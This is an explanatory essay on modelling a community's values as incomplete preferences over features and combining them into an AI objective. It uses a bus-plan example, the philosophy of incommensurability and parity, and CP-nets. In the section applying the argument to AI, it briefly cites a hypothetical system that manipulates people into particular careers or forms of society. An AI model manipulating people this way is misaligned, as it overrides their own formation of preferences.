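# Representing a community's values as partial preferences over features, and combining them into an AI objective

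## What does it mean to describe a community's values as partial preferences?

A partial preference ranks some pairs of options and may leave others unranked. A community's values are often partial in this way. Its members may all agree that one bus plan or chatbot answer is better than another, yet have no shared verdict on the next pair. Representing values this way matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. When a system serves many people, someone has to turn what those people value into an objective, meaning whatever the system's developers build or train it to pursue.

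AI objectives usually represent values as one number per outcome. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes reinforcement learning this way, with a system learning by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find the same assumption in the methods that train language models on human feedback, where the system optimises a reward or utility function that stands in for human preferences. When many people have a stake, developers can average their preferences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes one way to do this for allocating donor hearts. The method estimates how much weight each stakeholder puts on each feature of an outcome, scales every stakeholder's vector of weights to the same length,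 and takes the mean. The mean weights then give every outcome a score, which can serve as the objective.

A score of this kind ranks every pair, whether or not the community has a view on it. The alternative is to record only the comparisons people make and let the objective leave some pairs unranked. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is about AI systems that must act in other people's best interests, takes this approach, allowing objective functions to be partially ordered.

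### Four bus plans

Suppose a town must choose among four options, each a bus plan. Residents care about three features of a plan: coverage (how much of the town has a stop nearby), frequency and quiet. Each plan scores from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on each feature.

| Plan | Coverage | Frequency | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. A dominates C because it covers more of the town, is quieter and runs equally often. B dominates D because it has the same coverage and scores better on quiet and frequency. Dominance doesn't rank the other four pairs, because A and C each cover more of the town than B and D but run less often.

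The ranking can be drawn as a diagram with better plans higher up and a line wherever one plan dominates another. One line runs from A down to C and another from B down to D, with no line connecting the two pairs. A and B are both maximal options, since the town prefers no other plan to either of them. The town can therefore rule out C and D before deciding how much coverage a more frequent bus is worth.

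Mathematicians call such a ranking a preorder. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) defines a preorder as a relation, read "at least as good as", that is reflexive and transitive. Reflexive means that every plan is at least as good as itself. Transitive means that comparisons carry over, so any plan that matches or beats A also matches or beats every plan that A does. A preorder is complete if it also ranks every pair of plans, with ties allowed. The bus ranking is incomplete because it doesn't rank A against B.

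A preorder distinguishes two cases in which neither of two options is better. Indifference is an exact tie, in which each option is at least as good as the other. A commuter who looks only at frequency is indifferent between A and C, which both score 1. Incomparability means that neither option is at least as good as the other, as with A and B under dominance.

Incomparable plans can't be treated as tied. Suppose A is better than C, and B is unranked against both. A utility function gives every option a number, higher for better options and equal for ties. If "unranked" meant "equal", A and B would get the same number, and so would B and C. Then A and C would be equal too, although A is better. *Why Not Subagents?* makes this argument with pizza toppings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry states the general condition that only a complete and transitive ranking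 can have a utility function that matches it exactly.

A utility function can preserve every comparison in an incomplete ranking while adding new ones. For example, the sum of the three scores is 6 for A and B and 4 for C and D. Ranking by this sum keeps A above C and B above D, but it also puts A above D and B above C, and ties A with B and C with D. A full ranking that keeps every existing comparison and fills in the rest is called a completion, and an incomplete ranking usually has many.

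A ranking based on several features need not have gaps. A resident who ranks plans by coverage and breaks ties by frequency can order all four as A, C, B, D. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the general point that incommensurability is a relation among options rather than among objectives, and that it arises only where someone neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them.

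Some philosophers, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use "partial preference" for a ranking by a single aspect, such as cost, in contrast to a total preference, which takes everything into account. This differs from "partial" in the sense of "incomplete", which means that some pairs are left unranked. A ranking by coverage alone would be partial in the first sense even if it ranks every pair of plans.

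### From three features to three groups

Suppose the town has three groups of equal size. Commuters care only about frequency, pensioners only about coverage, and riverside residents only about quiet. Each group has a complete ranking. Commuters rank B first, then D, then A and C tied. Pensioners rank A first, then C, then B and D tied. Riverside residents rank A and B tied for first, then C and D tied.

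An aggregation rule, such as majority voting, turns the preferences of several people into one collective preference. Under the Pareto principle, the group ranks one plan at least as high as another if everyone in it does. A very cautious rule, which Eisermann calls the Pareto rule, makes these comparisons and no others.

| Pair | Coverage (pensioners) | Frequency (commuters) | Quiet (riverside) | Result |
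|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | A | tie | A | A above C |
| B, D | tie | B | B | B above D |
| A, B | A | B | tie | unranked |
| A, D | A | D | A | unranked |
| B, C | C | B | B | unranked |
| C, D | C | D | tie | unranked |

Each middle column shows which plan scores higher on one feature, and therefore which plan the matching group prefers. The last column shows the dominance ranking, which is also the unanimous ranking.

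Any partial ranking, however it arose, can be described as the unanimous verdict of imaginary judges who each have an opinion on every pair. This follows from a theorem of Donaldson and Weymark, cited in Andrikopoulos (2017), *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, that every preorder is the intersection of a collection of complete rankings, meaning the comparisons on which all of them agree. The judges could be people or considerations in one person's mind. In the bus example, commuters and pensioners alone give the same ranking, so it would not change if all the riverside residents moved away. The ranking therefore doesn't show who disagreed or how many they were.

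A community's conflicting preferences resemble one person's in form, but the two differ in how the conflict may be resolved. A resident torn between transit coverage and frequency can put coverage first because her father lives at the edge of town, or she can toss a coin, since she answers only to herself. A council that puts coverage first makes commuters wait longer to benefit pensioners, so it owes the commuters a reason.

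John Rawls based a famous objection to utilitarianism on this difference. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* illustrates it with a trip to the dentist, which is prudent because it spares the patient greater harm later. Utilitarians extend that reasoning across different people's lives, and Rawls replied that their theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". R. M. Hare disagreed, arguing in a passage that the blog post *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) reproduces that equal concern for everyone means giving equal weight to their interests, much as a prudent person weighs her own present and future interests.

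Hare may be right about concern, but the argument assumes a common scale for weighing people's preferences, and the residents' rankings do not supply one. Under the averaging method from the heart-transplant work, each feature gets a weight of one third, so A and B tie at 2 points while C and D tie at 4/3. If commuters made up half the town and the other two groups a quarter each, B would lead A by 2.25 to 1.75. Both results depend on treating a point of frequency for a commuter as worth a point of coverage for a pensioner, which may be fair but needs to be justified.

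Unlike a lone resident, the groups can also vote. Two of the three groups prefer A to D, and two prefer B to C, so a majority vote would fill those gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority solutions require the rankings to count equally, which is why people use them for the wishes of different persons and not for general aspects of a decision. A resident who cares mostly about frequency has no reason to give up D just because A wins on two of the three features. Flanigan and Si (2026) write in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that the challenge across people is to define an external rule for making trade-offs fairly, while the challenge within a person is to learn how that person wants to reconcile them.

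### Why a pair may be unranked

Gaps in a community's ranking have three sources: members disagree, a member is torn, or nobody asked.

The gap between A and B in the three-group town comes from disagreement between pensioners and commuters. Both groups have firm views, and a longer questionnaire would only confirm them.

A member who is torn between two options is harder to model, because she can look the same as someone who doesn't care. Flanigan and Si separate the two by keeping two totals for each comparison, one for the weighted evidence in favour of each side. If both totals are low, the person is indifferent, as most people would be about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are high and close together, the person is in conflict, as when the choice is between her mother and a thousand strangers. For example, a resident might give coverage and frequency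 a weight of 0.5 each. If each feature is scaled so that the gap between its best and worst scores is 1, she has 0.5 on each side when she compares A with B. A single utility score keeps only the difference, which is zero, so it can't distinguish her conflict from indifference.

The third source is that whoever compiles the ranking does not know everyone's full preferences. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) distinguishes two cases: some people may have compared only some of the options, or some may have given full rankings while others have given nothing. Asking people takes time and effort, and they may withhold their views for privacy. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) adds that a person may lack the information or computing resources to form a full ranking.

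The source of a gap matters in practice. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, ask whether a gap is an "absence of knowledge" or a "knowledge of absence". Suppose the town learns only that no plan beats A. If the town has a complete ranking without ties but hasn't uncovered all of it, A must be the best plan. If the gaps are real, A is only unbeaten, and B may be unbeaten too. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, attributes to the economist Amartya Sen a similar distinction between tentative incompleteness, where someone has not yet compared two options definitively, and assertive incompleteness, where she denies that they are comparable. Asking more questions may resolve tentative incompleteness, but pressing for an answer when the incompleteness is assertive risks creating a preference she didn't have.

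The shape of a finished ranking doesn't reliably show why two options were left unranked against each other. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), which uses one formal language for preferences, treats options in disconnected pieces of the diagram as a sign that people have not reported their preferences about some feature. That reading doesn't fit the bus plans, because A and B are in disconnected pieces even though the town knows every score and every group's opinion. It is better to record the reason for each gap while compiling the ranking.

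### The problems that follow

Several problems must be solved before a machine can schedule buses according to the residents' values. The first is to represent their preferences compactly, including the gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a bare list of comparisons takes up a lot of space and gives little guidance in new situations, so a usable representation has to apply to plans that nobody has drawn up yet.

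The council must then elicit the preferences. Flanigan and Si argue that if a survey forces the torn resident to pick A or B, it at best fails to record her conflict. At worst, she answers arbitrarily and the analyst draws the wrong conclusion.

Next someone has to combine the answers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as an election in which stakeholders are the voters and possible outputs are the candidates, but it doesn't specify how to count the votes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists equal weighting, consensus, maximising the welfare of whoever fares worst, and random choice among the candidates as ways to do this, and says each expresses a different normative priority. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) predicts that different methods will benefit different stakeholders.

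The machine has to act even when the community's preferences are incomplete. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. For example, buses must run on Monday, even if the ranking leaves timetables A and B both unbeaten and so doesn't determine which one to use.

All of this depends on whose preferences count, and Gabriel asks who has the right to decide which principles or objectives go into an AI system. In the bus town, the choice of who is consulted can alone decide the outcome, even under the cautious unanimity rule. Plan B ranks above every other plan if the pensioners are left out, and plan A does if the commuters are left out instead.

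## Why not give the community a single utility function?

A single utility function would avoid most of these problems. The town council could score every plan, carry out the one with the highest score, and do the same with next year's plans. But the scores describe the community's values only if the community already ranks every pair of plans.

The best-known account of what a utility function presupposes comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who studied choices between uncertain prospects in the 1940s. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the account's four axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The first two now cover uncertain prospects as well. Continuity means that preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both prospects doesn't change which one a person prefers. A community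 could satisfy the last three axioms and still have no view on how A compares with B, so the dispute is about completeness.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the utility axioms. He thought that the others also describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal. Someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the gamble when the odds are reversed, and be unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch. Aumann saw no reason why rationality should force her to, and built a utility theory without the axiom. In his theory, a preferred option still gets a higher number, but an option can have a higher number without being preferred. Likewise, the sum of the bus scores is higher for A than for D, although the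 town never preferred A to D.

### A quieter bus

The main reason to think that values really contain gaps is the small-improvement argument. Suppose the bus company offers plan A+, which is plan A with quieter engines. On coverage, frequency and quiet, A+ scores (3, 1, 3), against (3, 1, 2) for A and (1, 3, 2) for B. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
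3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good. A is therefore not better than B, worse than B, or equal to B.

Chang (2002) named the argument in *The Possibility of Parity*, and credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it and Joseph Raz with developing it. Under Raz's test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), two options have the "mark of incommensurability" if neither is better and one could improve without becoming better than the other. His example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry traces similar arguments about preferences to the 1950s.

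Nobody disputes that A+ is better than A, since it is quieter and otherwise identical. The other two premises are trivial if "better" means dominance, because dominance leaves both pairs unranked by design. They are substantive if "better" means a better bus plan for this town, all things considered.

Adding up the scores ranks A+ above B. A and B tie at 6, and quieter engines bring A+ to 7. Going from 2 to 3 on a three-point scale may not be a small improvement, but because A and B tie exactly, A+ would still rank above B if quiet rose only to 2.1. It is hard to believe that slightly quieter engines would settle the matter for a council that has spent all evening arguing about whether pensioners' access to a stop outweighs commuters' waiting time.

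### Is there a ranking that nobody knows?

Perhaps one plan is better and the council hasn't worked out which. Then it is false that neither is better, and A+ poses no puzzle. For example, if B is better than A by more than the quieter engines are worth, B is also better than A+.

Chang replies with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You have tasted both, and you are the authority on which tastes better to you. You judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It's hard to say what fact you could be missing. For cases where nobody has this kind of authority, Chang imagines an appointments committee comparing two philosophers' published work. After reading everything and consulting widely, its members conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent. A sceptic has to explain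 why careful people would keep making the same mistake.

The coffee case is convincing, but it only covers personal taste. The committee case is less convincing, because the members might reach the same verdict if one candidate were better by a margin too small for them to detect. The council resembles the committee, since no resident is the final authority on what is best for the town. But the council knows every score and every group's ranking, so it can only be ignorant of the correct rate of exchange between coverage and frequency. The ignorance explanation therefore works only if such a rate exists whether or not anyone in town has ever held a view on it.

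If a community has a single utility function, that function is the right objective for an AI system, and any gaps in the developers' estimate of it are temporary. The system could assign probabilities to several candidate functions, ask the questions that best distinguish them, and meanwhile choose the plan with the highest expected score.

### Is "better" just vague?

John Broome offers another explanation in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. According to Broome, "better" is vague in the way that "red" is. Some colours are definitely red, some definitely aren't, and others are borderline. Under supervaluation, a standard treatment of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise.

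Putting a weight on each feature is one way to make "better" precise for the bus plans. The table shows the plans' scores under three sets of weights.

| Weights (coverage, frequency, quiet) | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.0 | 2.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

A+ is better than A in every row, but how B compares with each of them varies from row to row. If the town's idea of a good bus service allows all three sets of weights, A+ is definitely better than A, but there is no definite answer about how B compares with either. The two disputed premises are then neither true nor false, so the small-improvement argument fails to show that A is neither better than B, worse than B, nor equally good.

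Broome used to support this view with a "collapsing principle". Under this principle, if it is definite that X isn't better than Y, but not definite that Y isn't better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. The principle makes France definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. It also makes China definitely better than France, so France must be definitely not large.

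What remains of Broome's case is mostly an argument about successive choices. Suppose the town picks B over A+ in spring and then A over B in autumn. It ends up with A when it could have had A+. If both pairs were genuinely unranked, each choice looks permissible and it is hard to say where the town went wrong. The vagueness view has an answer, because one of the two choices was a mistake under every row of the table. In the first two rows the mistake was passing up A+, and in the third it was giving up B. This is a real advantage, although defenders of gaps can appeal to the intentions or commitments that people form when they choose. (Money-pump arguments for completeness use similar sequences to show that an agent with gaps can lose out.)

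Chang objects that people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but not hard comparisons. If Jack and Jill each have to sort a man with thinning hair into a "bald" or a "not bald" pile, each may as well flip a coin, and they don't really disagree if their answers differ. Two councillors who differ over whether coverage matters more than frequency do disagree, and each can give reasons. The objection seems right about buses, but it only applies to vagueness as philosophers have usually understood it. Chang allows that there may be another kind whose borderline cases stay open to argument.

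On Broome's view, a single utility function would be one acceptable way of making the town's values precise. If Chang is wrong about arbitrary choice, developers could pick any acceptable set of weights, and keeping to it would prevent the slide from A+ to A. If Chang is right, they would have to defend their pick to the people who wanted a different set.

### A fourth relation

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows the options are incomparable. Most philosophers have assumed that if two things are comparable, the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Chang proposes a fourth possibility, that they are "on a par".

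Chang's argument for parity assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi because he is clearly more creative. Chang argues that a tiny change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Applying this to each sculptor in turn, back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, they must stand in a fourth, which is parity. Boot rejects this reasoning and agrees with Raz that the small-improvement argument shows incomparability, not a fourth relation.

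Chang points out an exception to the step about tiny changes, and it matters for the town. The step holds only when people can balance one consideration against another. It fails when the comparison follows a rule like the Pareto rule. For example, suppose plan A's frequency rises little by little from 1. Under the Pareto rule, A is still unranked against B at 2.9 but beats B at 3, so a tiny change has made incomparable plans comparable.

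So if the town compares plans only by unanimity among its groups, A and B are incomparable, not on a par. A single resident who balances coverage against frequency might find them on a par. The town could do the same only if it may balance one group's interests against another's, and Rawls and Hare disagreed about whether such balancing is permissible.

Parity is hard to represent with partial preferences as well as with utility functions. A preorder leaves two options unranked whether they are on a par or incomparable, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters to Chang, who thinks that a justified choice between two options requires them to be comparable. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value, and that this distortion becomes misalignment when machines act on it at scale. Chang wants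 AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, who can then commit themselves to one option. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that keeping a human in the loop is insufficient in many settings, and that agents that pursue several goals at once through multi-objective optimisation can't identify incommensurable options in the first place.

If Raz is right and options A and B are incomparable, there is no hidden ranking for a system to learn. Its objective should then leave them unranked, and choosing either is rationally permissible.

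### Having many values doesn't guarantee gaps

People often trace the case against a single scale to Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* suggested that different kinds of liberty may clash as absolute and incommensurable values. Value pluralism is the view that several basic values, such as liberty and equality, don't reduce to one. People can too quickly conclude from this view that options serving different values are incomparable.

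The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pluralism alone doesn't entail gaps in a person's preferences. Mozart and Talentlessi show creativity in different ways, and everyone can still rank them. Similarly, a plan that adds a stop on one more street but runs a single bus a week is worse than plan B, even for most people who care a great deal about coverage. The resident who ranks by coverage and breaks ties by frequency has two values and no gaps. Pluralism makes gaps possible, but showing that a particular pair is one takes something like the small-improvement argument.

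A sense of loss doesn't show that two options are incomparable either. James Griffin pointed out that people confuse incomparability with irreplaceability. You can clearly prefer two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Likewise, a neighbourhood that loses its bus stop loses something that shorter waits elsewhere don't replace, even if the new plan is better overall.

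Raz had a different reason for expecting gaps. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. Chang objected that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a problem for a general theory of value, but it matters less to someone recording a community's values, because its conventions are part of what she is trying to record.

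### The case for one scale

A transport department trades coverage against frequency whenever it moves a bus between routes. Andersson and Herlitz observe that justifying a trade-off seems to presuppose comparability, since the gain has to make up for the loss. The choice also seems to reveal a rate of exchange. A and B are equally quiet, but A leads by two points on coverage and B by two points on frequency, so a weighted sum ranks A above B exactly when coverage has more weight. A council that runs A has acted as if coverage mattered at least as much as frequency. Defenders of a single scale conclude that the council should publish its weights so that commuters can see them and object.

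Weights are also convenient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are critics of utility functions, grant that a good part of their usefulness comes from being compact. Three numbers are enough to rank any new plan. (Harsanyi's theorem is another well-known argument for adding up people's utilities, but it assumes that their preferences are already complete.)

The argument's weak point is that it infers a ranking from a choice. Broome, who rejects Raz's kind of incomparability, still holds that you can rationally choose between two options without thinking that either is better. Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't decide what to eat, was irrational not to choose. A council that had to send its timetable to the printer on Friday might choose to run A by tossing a coin. That choice would not be evidence that the town values coverage more.

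A person's choices may not fit any set of weights. Choosing A over B requires coverage to weigh at least as much as frequency, but choosing B over A+ requires frequency to outweigh coverage by at least half the weight on quiet. No weights meet both requirements if quiet has any positive weight. A machine that maximises one weighted sum never makes both choices, so some set of weights always fits what it chooses.

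The argument from inspection still holds despite this reply. It is easier to challenge a published weight than a councillor's hunch, and a town that needs a formula is better off with one it can read. But giving coverage a weight of 0.5 is a decision, and it doesn't show that the town values coverage at 0.5.

### Applying the argument to AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the philosophical argument to AI alignment. They give the example of a person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, and a utility function can't represent this. They also cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of people's preferences.

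That follows if the gaps are genuine, but some approximations are worse than others. A utility function that keeps all of the town's comparisons is wrong only where it fills gaps, and whether it chooses A or B, the town still gets a plan that dominance doesn't rule out. A function that ranked C above A would make a much worse error.

They also argue that incomplete preferences needn't be irrational, and that an AI system should faithfully represent the gaps in ours. Otherwise it might reliably promote one outcome over another before people have formed a preference between them. Their example is a system that manipulates people into particular careers or forms of society because its programming ranks those as best. The argument is strong where a machine can shape what people want. It is weaker for the bus plans, because some timetable has to run, and a system with no preference between A and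 B could still reliably favour A through a fixed default. Preventing that requires a suitable choice rule as well as a representation of the gap.

Their position leaves room for utility functions. They think people are typically willing to trade off their values within a narrow task, so a local utility function may suit a tool with a limited job. They don't claim that an AI system with complete preferences is impossible to align, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale. Scheduling buses is a very narrow task, so the remaining doubt is whether commuters and pensioners have agreed to the trade-off or someone has made it for them.

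Spizzirri (2026) goes further in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that if Berlin is right that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, then no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function ranks everything. This doesn't follow, because a person can rank options without a common measure for the values involved. The resident who puts coverage first has no rate of exchange between coverage and frequency, yet giving A, C, B and D the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represents her ranking perfectly. Spizzirri's conclusion also requires that some pairs of options have no ranking at all, a claim that the small-improvement argument supports but pluralism alone does not.

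Spizzirri accepts that a system can represent plural values by keeping every option that no other option dominates. But to act, the system must select one of them, and Spizzirri sees three ways to do so, each with a problem. Using implicit weights puts the options back on a single scale. Choosing arbitrarily means giving up the claim that the system is aligned, and asking a human every time becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows.

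The objection to arbitrary choice is the least convincing of these. If the town has ruled out C and D and doesn't rank A against B, a machine that tosses a coin between A and B respects every preference the town has. It would be misaligned only if there were a further fact about which plan the town wants, and Spizzirri's own reading of Berlin is that there are no correct weights to discover. A coin toss may still be unfair to the commuters, who could reasonably ask for a vote or for turns, but that complaint is about how the town settles its disagreements and would apply equally to a human council.

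## How are partial preferences over features written down?

The four bus plans make only six pairs, so the council could write down a verdict on each. But ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans and 523,776 pairs, which is too many to judge one by one, so a community needs a short list of statements that each cover many pairs.

Dominance needs only ten statements, each giving the better value of one feature, such as "quiet is better than loud". But it ranks only 58,025 pairs of plans, about 11% of the total. If one plan dominates another, then for each feature both plans have the better value, neither does, or only the dominant plan does. That allows 3¹⁰ combinations, less the 1,024 in which the two plans are identical. Dominance also assumes that the better value of a feature never depends on the other features, but people's preferences often do depend on them. For example, a diner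 may want white wine with fish and red wine with vegetables.

### Conditional preference networks

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, can record the diner's preference. A CP-net consists of a graph and a set of tables (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004, *CP-nets*). The graph has an arrow from one feature, the "parent", to another if the preferred value of the second depends on the value of the first. Each feature's table gives its preferred value for every combination of its parents' values.

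Each line in a preference table applies only when all else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

The tables stay short if each feature has few parents. A feature with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ lines. Ten features with at most two parents each need no more than 35 lines in total, as long as the arrows don't form a loop. A feature that depended on all nine others would need 512 lines by itself.

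An "improving flip" changes one feature of an option to a value ranked higher in its table and leaves the other features unchanged. If a chain of improving flips leads from one option to another, the second option is better. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in a CP-net without loops, such a chain exists exactly when the second option ranks above the first in every full ranking consistent with the tables. If no chain links two options in either direction, the first ranks above the second in some of these full rankings and below it in others.

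Boutilier and colleagues assume that the person has a complete ranking and that the CP-net records only part of it. Gaps in the CP-net are therefore what Cailloux and Destercke call an absence of knowledge. The same tables can also describe someone whose ranking really is incomplete, but a reader can't tell from the tables which case applies.

### A CP-net for the buses

The bus features can be turned into yes-or-no variables by counting a score of 2 or 3 as a yes and a score of 1 as a no. The four plans remain distinct, but some detail disappears. For example, A+, the version of plan A with quieter engines, becomes identical to A. CP-nets also allow features with more than two values, so a council that cared about engine noise could keep the three-point scale.

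Suppose a resident tells the council that if coverage is wide, quiet matters more to her than frequency. A CP-net has no line for this, because each line compares two values of one feature, not the importance of two features. (An extension called TCP-nets adds such statements.) The council can ask what lies behind her view. She explains that with wide coverage the buses would pass her bedroom window, so if they are loud she wants fewer of them. Otherwise she wants more. Those preferences fit into a CP-net:

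| Feature | Parents | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | none | wide over narrow |
| Quiet | none | quiet over loud |
| Frequency | coverage, quiet | infrequent over frequent if coverage is wide and buses are loud; otherwise frequent over infrequent |

Three yes-or-no features give eight possible plans. The four that nobody has proposed are labeled E, F, G and H in the next table, which shows the order that follows from her preferences.

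| Plan | Coverage | Frequency | Quiet | Plans ranked above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | wide | frequent | quiet | none |
| A | wide | infrequent | quiet | E |
| B | narrow | frequent | quiet | E |
| C | wide | infrequent | loud | A, E |
| F | wide | frequent | loud | A, C, E |
| G | narrow | infrequent | quiet | A, B, E |
| D | narrow | frequent | loud | A, B, C, E, F |
| H | narrow | infrequent | loud | all the others |

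A beats D through a chain of three flips. Widening D's coverage gives F. Because F has wide coverage and loud buses, running fewer buses is an improvement, and gives C. Making the buses quieter then turns C into A.

A and B stay unranked because no chain links them. Getting from A to B would require narrowing the coverage, which is never an improvement for her. Getting from B to A would require running fewer buses, which she wants only if coverage is wide and the buses are loud. B's buses are quiet, and making them loud is never an improvement either.

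Her original statement now follows from the tables. She prefers A (quiet but infrequent) to F (frequent but loud) among the wide plans, and leaves the matching narrow plans, G and D, unranked.

The CP-net ranks 22 of the 28 pairs, compared with 19 under dominance. Among the council's four plans, it adds two comparisons, A over D and C over D. C over D may surprise her, since she never said that coverage matters more than frequency. But frequency depends on coverage in her tables, and Boutilier and colleagues point out that parent features take priority over the features that depend on them. The council should check some of these implied comparisons with her before relying on them.

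### The cost of finding and comparing options

Finding the best option is easy if the tables are complete and the arrows don't form a loop. Each feature without parents gets its preferred value. Then each remaining feature, following the arrows, gets the value preferred given its parents' values. For the resident, this gives wide, then quiet, then frequent, which is plan E. The method also works when some values are fixed in advance. If the town has already bought loud buses, her best plan is wide and infrequent, which is C.

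The method is less useful when a budget rules out some combinations of features. The town can't afford E, so the council has to compare the plans it can afford, and comparing two given options can be much harder than finding the best one. If the features are yes-or-no and the graph is a tree, so each feature has at most one parent, the work of comparing two options grows only with the square of the number of features. Even then, a chain may have to change a feature and later change it back. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with five features in which the only chain has nine flips.

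They prove that comparison is NP-complete for some more complex graphs without loops, so no known method is fast in every case. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that comparison is PSPACE-complete when loops are allowed. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

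These results don't matter much for buses, because a computer can search all 1,024 plans with ten features almost instantly. But forty features allow about a trillion options, and the problem could arise for an AI system that has to compare two given answers, each described by dozens of features.

Sorting a list of options so that it never contradicts the tables takes less computation. If the tables have no loops, the work grows with the number of features times the square of the number of options. For the resident, the lists A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D are both acceptable. A council that published one of them would have to explain that the order of A and B doesn't express a preference.

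Merging several people's CP-nets also takes a lot of computation, because the best merged table can be exponentially larger than the tables that go into it. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) studies a shortcut for CP-nets in which each feature has at most one parent. For each feature, the shortcut uses the one person's table that disagrees least with everyone else's. The total disagreement is then at most a third higher than the minimum. This is quick, but it means that one resident's table represents the whole town's preferences on that feature.

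### Preferences that don't fit

Some simple rankings have no exact CP-net. Take the resident who ranks plans by coverage and breaks ties by frequency. All else equal, she always prefers wide to narrow and frequent to infrequent. A CP-net with those two lines leaves a wide, infrequent plan unranked against a narrow, frequent one, although she firmly prefers the wide one. Adding an arrow between the features doesn't help, because neither preference depends on the other feature. (A set of utility functions could record her ranking.)

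CP-nets also leave out how strongly people prefer one value to another. Boutilier and colleagues accept this because many people can't or won't give detailed numbers but find it natural to make "all else equal" statements. As a result, a council can't use the tables to find out how much extra waiting a resident would accept for a stop on her street.

### Writing down ethical priorities

CP-nets can also record rules about what people ought to do. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* treats an obligation as a community's preference for complying over not complying, all else equal. Its example is Cattown, where the mayor forbids dogs because most residents dislike them. Residents also dislike fences, but a house with a dog should have one. This rule is hard to express in standard logics of obligation, because an ideal Cattown has neither dogs nor fences. In a CP-net, the preference about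 fences depends on whether there is a dog. Having a dog with a fence then ranks above having a dog without one, and below having no dog.

A few people in Cattown love dogs, but the CP-net leaves their view out because the mayor decided that the majority's preferences would count as the town's. Readers can't infer this decision from the tables.

Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable use one CP-net for a person's preferences and another for the ethical priorities that should constrain them. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a system that measures the distance between the orders the two CP-nets represent. If the distance is below a threshold, the system acts on the person's preferences. Otherwise it goes through the person's ranking until it finds a compromise that is within a second threshold of what the ethical priorities recommend.

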